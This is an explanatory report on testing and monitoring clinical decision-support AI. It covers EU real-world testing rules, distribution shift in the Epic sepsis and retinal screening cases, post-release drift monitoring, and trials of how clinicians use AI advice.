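The AI Act mostly excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that calling the software a "beta" does not change this. THEMIS 5.0 adds that public research funding does not automatically exempt a project either.

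The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people before sale, outside the supervised programmes known as sandboxes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Before the test, the supplier has to:

- write a plan that covers the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring, and send it to the national market surveillance authority
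- get the authority's approval, which it can assume after 30 days without an answer, unless national law has no provision for tacit approval
- register the test in an EU database
- get informed consent from the people who take part
- give the hospital instructions for use, and agree with it who is responsible for what

During the test, the supplier has to:

- finish within six months, or within 12 if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time
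- oversee the test, together with the hospital, through qualified people who have the authority to act
- ensure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs
- let participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and delete their data if they ask
- report serious incidents, then fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test

The authority can inspect without warning, and the supplier is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage. The supplier still needs an ethical review where the law requires one.

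Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. In July 2026, the European Union extended it to products under certain safety laws, including medical devices such as the ward alert. The rules on clinical investigations of devices still apply, so a hospital test may need approval under both. This makes tacit approval less worrying for the alert than for recruitment software, which may have no other regulator checking the test plan.

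Consent is the hardest condition to meet on a ward. Under Article 61, participants must be told the test's aims, its expected duration, their right to refuse and how to ask that staff disregard an output. Many of the sickest patients are too confused or ill to understand this, so a test limited to people who can consent will tend to leave out those who most need an alert.

Refusals also weaken a cluster trial. Suppose a fifth of patients on the alert wards refuse, so the software ignores them, but the testers still compare all patients on both kinds of ward. If those who refuse have the same risk as everyone else, the average fall in harm shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6, and the trial needs 153 wards per arm instead of 96. The testers could compare only consenting patients from both kinds of ward, but staff and patients would often know which wards have the alert, which could affect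 who consents.

The time limit is less of a problem because six months is enough for a small supervised trial, and 12 months would cover the eight-month rollout above. A trial across several countries would need approval in each. Article 60 applies only before a system goes on sale, so it fits early trials best. Hospitals can run the large cluster trial later under the rules for medical research.

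It is unclear whether a silent trial needs approval under Article 60. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. The alert is intended to inform nurses, but nobody sees it during a silent trial, so the trial may fall outside this definition. However, the software does process live data about real patients to check its performance. A supplier would be wise to ask the authority first. Data protection law applies either way.

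The amendments also added Article 60a to the EU AI Act, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. Each state that does so must adopt its own framework that includes most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent and the time limit. The framework need not require the AI's outputs to be reversible, possibly because some, such as a car's emergency braking, cannot be reversed.

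### Sandboxes

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a public authority agrees on a plan with the supplier and supervises the development and testing of a system for a limited time. The July 2026 amendments gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one AI sandbox working, a year longer than before. If the project includes tests on real people, the sandbox plan now has to incorporate the real-world testing plan. The EU's AI Office may also run a sandbox for some of the systems it supervises, mainly those built on the supplier's own general-purpose model.

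Sandboxes are voluntary and also open to systems that are not high-risk. A supplier that is unsure how to meet a vague requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, can get advice from the authority before finishing the product. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some countries may give their authorities more resources than others do, and that suppliers might choose a sandbox because it is less strict.

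Common rules should reduce that risk, but they have been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* invited comments on a draft implementing act, a set of binding detailed rules, until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), commented on the draft in March, and in April the Parliament's researchers reported that the Commission had not yet adopted one. The July amendments widened the task to include rules on how authorities govern the sandboxes and cooperate. Article 60 separately requires the Commission to specify the detailed contents of a testing plan.

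In December 2026, EU member states reached a broader agreement on sandboxes for innovations of all kinds. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's September proposal as apparently modest and non-binding, but sees it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Under the common principles that member states agreed on, a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). For a hospital, the remaining protections matter more than the exemptions, because its patients bear the risk of the experiment.

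### Testing failures without harming patients

Leaving half the wards without an alert is acceptable only while experts don't know whether the alert helps, and only if those wards keep their usual care. An independent committee should review the results during the trial and be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

Deliberately causing failures is harder to justify when real patients are involved. Testers can delete laboratory results from stored records without hurting anyone, but disconnecting a patient's oxygen sensor to see whether the nurse notices, or showing the nurse a falsely low risk score, would put the patient in danger.

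Waiting for failures to happen by themselves takes too long. If a sensor fails unnoticed in 1 of every 200 stays, and 5% of patients deteriorate independently of this, both happen in about 1 stay in 4,000. Even the large cluster trial, with 9,600 patients on the alert wards, would include only two or three such cases.

Testers can learn more by testing the software separately from the people who use it. To test the software, they can run a second, hidden copy on the same live data and corrupt only that copy's input. Nurses continue to see the normal copy's scores, and comparing the two sets of scores shows how a dead sensor would affect the alert on today's patients.

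Testers can use a simulated ward with actors or mannequins to study how staff respond to the system. In one possible test, 60 nurses each look after several simulated patients, one of whom deteriorates after a sensor has failed. Half of the nurses see "no score available" on the screen, and the rest see nothing unusual. If 24 of the 30 nurses with the message find the deteriorating patient within 15 minutes, and 15 of the other 30 do, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 53. Such a result could justify adding the message to the screen, even though the test is small.

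Nobody can simulate every failure, so the choice of scenarios matters. The European Defence Agency's working group suggests identifying the factors that make situations critical, looking for their causes, and grouping situations that share a cause. For the alert, one group might be failures that look like a stable patient, whether caused by a loose sensor, a frozen screen or a network fault. Testing one or two scenarios from each group is more useful than testing 20 variations of a loose sensor.

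Simulation has limits that better equipment won't remove. Nurses in a simulation expect something to go wrong, and in this test a failure occurs in every session rather than once in thousands of stays. They will probably notice more failures than they would on an ordinary night shift. A test with a mannequin also can't show whether finding the patient sooner would have prevented a death. Similarly, under American law, an assessment of military equipment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

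## Why does performance change between the laboratory and the field?

A decision support system can perform well on stored records but badly on a hospital ward, even if its software has no fault, because the patients and the data differ. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Such a shift can have several different causes, and the repair depends on the cause.

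### What changes on the way to the ward

Patients in the field may differ from those used to develop the system in ways that change what a reading means. Many older people take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so they can deteriorate without a racing pulse. If a supplier developed a hospital's deterioration alert on mostly younger patients and its score relies heavily on heart rate, the alert will miss more cases on a ward for the elderly. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed cases but add false alerts. Giving the model each patient's medicines or retraining it on older patients would be better.

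Prevalence can differ between hospitals even if deteriorating patients look the same everywhere. Suppose the alert moves from a hospital where 5% of patients deteriorate to one where 2% do, and its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. In 10,000 admissions, it goes off for 160 of the 200 deteriorating patients and 980 of the 9,800 others. Only 14% of alerts are correct, down from about 30%. Nurses' workload falls only from 1,350 alerts to 1,140, while true alerts fall by 60%.

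Any probabilities on the screen will also be too high. If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the hospital can correct them without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

For a patient with an alert, the old odds of having the condition are 400 to 950, or 0.42. Prevalence falls from 5% to 2%, so the prevalence odds fall from 5/95 to 2/98, which is a factor of 0.39. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives new odds of 0.16, or a probability of 14%. This correction is wrong if the patients also differ in other ways.

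New equipment can change a system's inputs. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test of software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The developers had used photographs that hospital experts took with fixed cameras after widening the patients' pupils with drops. In the test, field workers in India went from house to house and used a handheld camera, without drops, to photograph 11,199 people. The software flagged about 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only about 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. Because the camera, the operators and the use of drops all changed, the result doesn't show which mattered most.

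Recording habits can differ even when the equipment is identical. Suppose nurses at one hospital measure breathing rate every hour, while nurses at another measure it only when a patient worries them. At the second hospital, a recent reading is itself a warning sign. A model that learned this pattern at the second hospital would give every patient at the first a risk score that is too high.

Some inputs arrive later on the ward than stored records suggest. For example, a record may date a blood test to when the nurse took the sample rather than when the result came back. Other inputs reflect a judgment the doctor has already made. If an alert counts an order for antibiotics as a sign of infection, it will look very accurate on stored records, because doctors order antibiotics for patients they already believe to be infected. On the ward, such an alert goes off after the doctor has acted.

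Finally, some inputs are unusable. The Hospitalist reports that, in one comparison, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, against 14.5% from specialist clinics. Suppliers often leave unusable inputs out of their accuracy figures. If the ward alert can't calculate a score for a fifth of deteriorating patients and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 64% of all deteriorating patients.

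### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

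| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. Only 183 had not received them in time, so the hospital would have needed to check about 38 patients with alerts for each one it might have helped.

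Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used billing codes to define sepsis and timed its onset differently. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A model will look better than it is if it uses part of a patient's treatment to predict a label based on treatment.

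Results for this version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84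 for the first version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
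| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Sepsis is more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which alone would raise the share of flagged visits that involved sepsis. Michigan's share was nevertheless smaller, because the model's specificity was much lower there. Wong, Currey and colleagues think differences between patients explain much of this. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. More of their sepsis also began after admission, when it is harder to predict.

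The last row of the table shows the effect of a late input. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. However, no model can give much warning of sepsis that is already present when the patient arrives.

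The share of correct alerts also depends on how alerts and successes are counted. The table counts each visit once, however many alerts it produced. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts as a success, staff have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each success. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts considerably, but most of the rest were still false. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that a quarter of its alerts are correct, while nurses on the same wards find that about one in twenty is.

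### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, so patients could wait up to ten weeks for someone to read their eye photographs. Google's software could read them in ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics, watched screening sessions and interviewed the nurses. This work ran alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy.

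The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on good images and set it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Under the study's rules, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the pictures. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

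When the software worked, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. The researchers also changed the rule on rejected photographs during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review these images with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. Google then held workshops in which nurses and specialists redesigned the workflow for future sites.

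*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same photographs. Specificity was almost identical. The patients came for screening between December 2018 and March 2020, so the figures don't measure performance in the workflows Google designed later. They show that software can match specialists on accuracy while its rejections send patients on unnecessary journeys.

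*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people. The team, which included Google staff, took a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. On readable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. All 146 patients with severe disease got a referral, but by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be about 2%. The sample omits photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest to grade.

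The software still rejected 20.9% of photographs, about the same share as in Thailand, although clinics in India took up to three pictures of each eye and then used drops if necessary. The ophthalmologists found only 13.1% unreadable, so they could read at least 351 of the 947 that the software rejected. The problem mainly affects older patients, with about a third of photographs unreadable for people over 60, compared with 15% for younger people. Brant and colleagues note that a clinic could relax the quality limit. Fewer people would then make needless trips, but the software would probably make more mistakes on the extra photographs.

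### A chatbot with real users

A medical chatbot's performance in the field depends partly on how users word their prompts. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help got worse results than a Google search would have given, because of how they wrote their prompts.

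A laboratory test usually gives the model a full description of the case. In the field, someone with a sudden, severe headache might type only "bad headache, what should I take?" and not mention that it came on suddenly, which could be the reason to go to hospital. A chatbot could learn this by asking when the headache began, so newer models may do better. Testing whether they do requires people who describe a problem in their own words, because even very difficult written cases already contain the relevant facts.

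### Monitoring after release

A hospital can monitor a system's inputs and scores from the first day. One common measure, which banks use for credit scores, is the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

When the supplier tested the ward alert, its high, middle and low risk bands contained 13.5%, 10% and 76.5% of patients. Suppose they now contain 20%, 12% and 68%. The population stability index is 0.04, and by the usual rule of thumb anything below 0.1 is stable. Yet nurses are getting almost 50% more alerts. The hospital should also set limits on measures that matter to its staff, such as the number of alerts per shift.

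A change in the inputs may be harmless, as when new thermometers read a tenth of a degree higher. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If the hospital opens a step-down unit and sends fewer patients to intensive care, the same readings will be followed less often by the event the alert predicts. Regulators and researchers use "drift" for both kinds of change, but a hospital can detect the second kind only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

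Checking a system's predictions against outcomes takes time. The hospital knows within days whether a patient deteriorated, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For eye screening, experts have to grade the photographs again. Google's team sampled about 400 photographs each quarter from all users of the software. At the rates in India, about 13 of these would be readable and show severe disease. Even if the software caught all 13, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 77% to 100%. Samples of this size can quickly reveal a jump in rejected photographs, but it would take years of them to estimate precisely how often the software misses disease.

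The hospital also has to decide how large a drop in the share of correct alerts should trigger a review. The ward alert goes off about 112 times a month, and about 30% of alerts are correct. Chance alone gives that monthly share a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

| Limit | Review if the share of correct alerts is | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to notice a real fall to 22% |
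| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | Below 21% | About 24% | Under 3 months |
| 3 standard deviations | Below 17% | About 2% | About a year |

Methods that add up small shortfalls from month to month, such as the CUSUM chart, can detect a lasting fall in performance sooner for the same number of false alarms.

All of this depends on adequate records. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, gives a system's logs three general purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the hospital monitor it in use. Its examples of events to log include changes in sensor readings, data quality, security status and the accuracy of predictions. An authority should be able to tell from the logs whether the system was working within its intended purpose and in the version the provider put on the market.

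If the ward alert's log also recorded the software version, the hospital could check whether a rise in alerts began on the day of an update. But the software can't log a change in its own accuracy without data on which patients deteriorated, so the hospital has to link the logs to patients' records.

### Updates approved in advance

Monitoring is of limited use if every repair needs a new application to the regulator. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will develop and test them. It can then make those changes without a new application.

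A plan for the ward alert might allow retraining once a year if sensitivity stays at or above 78% overall and 70% on every ward. Adding nurses' notes as a new input would need a separate application unless the plan covered it. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned in its first conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

Such plans let manufacturers correct drift faster, but the regulator must rely on a test that the manufacturer will run later. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. The plan should therefore specify the test data as well as the pass mark. Otherwise, a manufacturer could retrain the model on flawed records and then approve it using records with the same flaw.

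The FDA has also asked which measures and data hospitals and manufacturers use to assess device performance in use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. The consultation opened on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and closed on 1 December. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that many device evaluations rely mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA stressed that the document was neither draft guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

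In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after release among other topics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of classifying risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output matters. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October the FDA included AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

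The most practical step came in December 2026, when the FDA commissioned a system to monitor AI devices after release. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that regulators had no central way to track more than 1,600 authorised devices. None of these steps by itself requires a manufacturer to measure its product's accuracy on a ward.

### When a useful alert looks worse

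Even complete and punctual records can mislead, because a correct alert looks false if treatment prevents the deterioration it predicted. Suppose treatment prevents 100 of the 400 correctly predicted events:

| | If nobody acted on alerts | After treatment prevents 100 events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 400 | 300 |
| Alerts that look false | 950 | 1,050 |
| Misses | 100 | 100 |
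| Sensitivity | 80% | 75% |
| Share of alerts that look right | 30% | 22% |

The alert has spared 100 patients from harm, which has made both figures worse. If treatment had prevented all 400 events, the recorded sensitivity would be zero. A hospital with the monthly limits above would eventually investigate the alert because preventing harm had lowered its measured performance.

We can't tell from the records whether this has happened. Suppose instead that patients were healthier that year, so only 400 would have deteriorated, and that the model had become worse and caught 300 of them. If it also gave alerts for 1,050 stable patients, every number in the right-hand column would be the same. That would be a reason to repair the alert, whereas the first explanation is a reason to keep it.

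Feedback can also make a system look better than it is. The sepsis definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose alerts prompt doctors to order both for 100 patients who don't have sepsis but whose organs are failing for another reason. Those patients now count as sepsis cases that the model predicted. With the ward alert's figures, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 83% and the share of correct alerts from 30% to 37%. Feedback therefore tends to make a system look worse if the label records harm, and better if it records treatment.

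This could have favoured the second Epic version over the first, because only the second was sending alerts during the test. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracy figures may be too high, and say the problem has no standard solution. They suggest the effect was small, because the sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch and staff had already been working with alerts from the first version. Testing both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

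### Three remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to withhold some alerts at random, which amounts to a silent trial on some of the patients. If shown alerts prevent a quarter of the predicted events, one year at the hospital would look like this:

| Alerts withheld | Preventable events that the hospital allows | Reduction in deterioration when staff see the alert (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
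| 10% (135) | 10 | 7 percentage points (−1 to 15) |
| 50% (675) | 50 | 7 percentage points (3 to 12) |

Withholding a tenth of the alerts would harm about ten patients and still not establish that the alert helps. Withholding half would be enough to show whether it helps, but 50 patients would suffer an event that the hospital could have prevented. As in any controlled trial, withholding is defensible only while the benefit is in doubt, so the best time to do it is when a system or a major update is new.

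*Causal models* use existing records to estimate what would have happened without the alert, so no patient has to go without one. The simplest version compares alerts that nurses acted on with alerts they did not act on. Suppose 450 of the 1,350 patients with alerts look ill at the bedside, and 270 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The other 900 look well, and 130 of them would deteriorate. Nurses treat only the first group and prevent 100 of the 270 deteriorations. The records then show that 170 of 450 treated patients (38%) and 130 of 900 untreated patients (14%) deteriorated. The simple comparison would wrongly suggest that responding to an alert more than doubles the risk, because the treated patients were already more likely to deteriorate.

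A better model would adjust for how ill each patient looked, but hospitals rarely record this in a usable form. Even if they did, adjustment would fail here, because nurses treated everyone who looked ill and left no similar untreated patients to compare them with. The hospital could instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are almost equally ill but don't trigger an alert. This comparison is more convincing, though it measures the alert's effect only for borderline patients.

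The third remedy is to use a *proxy outcome*, a substitute that treatment can't erase. The hospital might count a patient as a true case if they deteriorated or received emergency treatment. This would include the 100 prevented events and bring sensitivity back to 80%. But it would also count patients as true cases if a false alert led to unnecessary treatment, which is the same error as in the sepsis labels. Alternatively, doctors who don't know about the alert could review the records up to the moment it went off. This would avoid both errors, but doctors' time is expensive.

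For routine monitoring, the best compromise seems to be to have doctors review a random sample of records and to count all deteriorations per 10,000 admissions. If the share of correct alerts falls, but reviewers still find most alerts justified and fewer patients deteriorate, the alert is probably helping. If reviewers find fewer alerts justified, the hospital should look for a change in its patients, equipment or software.

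## Do people decide better with the system's advice?

An accurate system helps only if people decide better with it than without it. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an accurate model does not necessarily improve the reasoning of the clinicians it advises. Clinicians may reject good advice and accept bad advice.

Suppose a nurse and a program separately judge whether each of 1,000 patients needs an urgent visit:

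| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nurse right** | 650 | 100 | 750 |
| **Nurse wrong** | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The nurse now sees the program's answer before deciding. In the 200 cases where only the program is right, the nurse accepts its answer 60% of the time, which gains 120 right answers. In the 100 cases where only the nurse is right, the nurse switches to the program's wrong answer half the time, which leaves 50 right answers. Together with the 650 cases where both are right, the total is 820, which is better than the nurse alone (750) but worse than the program alone (850).

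*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice on a case one would have got right alone, as the nurse does 50 times. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice on a case one would have got wrong, which happens 80 times. If the nurse accepts a share a of the helpful corrections and a share h of the harmful ones, then:

right answers = 650 + 200a + 100(1 − h)

A nurse who tossed a coin at every disagreement with the program would get 800 cases right, only 20 fewer than this nurse, who judged when to follow the advice. Advice from a program that is more accurate than the user can therefore improve decisions even if the user can't tell good advice from bad.

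Testers can learn little about the effect of advice from how often people follow it. This nurse sides with the program in 170 of the 300 disagreements, or 57%. Another nurse who accepted 170 helpful corrections and no harmful ones would have the same rate, but would be right in 920 cases. To tell the two nurses apart, testers need to know what each would have decided without the advice.

Few trials in real clinics record whether people decide better with the system's advice. Trials usually measure the process (what staff do), error rates (how often experts judge a decision wrong) or patient outcomes. Of 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, eight measured effects on clinicians and five measured effects on patients.

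### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Lund University explains that the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

The final results appeared in January 2026. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these figures:

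| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

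The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it doesn't show how much women benefited. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed, respectively. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, in which case AI got those women diagnosed earlier, while others might never have caused harm.

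MASAI is good evidence for the whole procedure, which also cut the number of readings by about 44%. The trial can't show how well radiologists used the AI's advice, because the AI also decided how many of them read each image.

### A language model adviser in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each patient's record during the visit. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow bell signaled advice, and the officer had to acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

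*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had in effect assigned officers to the two groups at random within each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which officers had the tool.

The officers changed how they worked only after a push from management. At first they left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. Visits also took longer when officers saw the warnings, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

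The physicians also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. But two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). More seriously, the physicians judged the notes alone, and the tool prompted officers to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better.

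The patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. Fewer than 40% answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

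A later trial at Penda, with three of the same authors, used treatment failure as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

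After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw comparison pointed the other way, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another saw 90 with it and 585 without. If the first clinic treated sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Either way, the trial rules out a large benefit but leaves a small one possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

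Expert reviewers again preferred the notes from the AI group, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases, so under-reliance seems to have been the bigger problem. A newer model might give better advice, but that would not help with warnings that officers already ignored.

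### Better notes or better care?

A Nigerian experiment helps to explain why a system's advice can improve clinical notes more than patients' health. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 health workers at two clinics to write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after reading a language model's comments. The first plan showed what the worker would have done alone. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

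The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The comments also had mixed effects on laboratory testing, leading workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative but add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative.

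Abaluck and colleagues also measured whether the workers could pick out the good advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In this they were similar to the coin-tossing nurse, although their adviser was much weaker than the nurse's.

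A reviewer who reads only the notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but can't see a symptom that the worker missed. Neither can a language model that reads the same notes. The model can make a plan more consistent with an incomplete record, and the reviewer will rate the plan higher for it. The study avoided this problem by using on-site physicians, although one physician's judgement is an imperfect reference. The study also took place at two private clinics, where workers knew that their plans would not affect treatment.

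### Warnings about hospital patients

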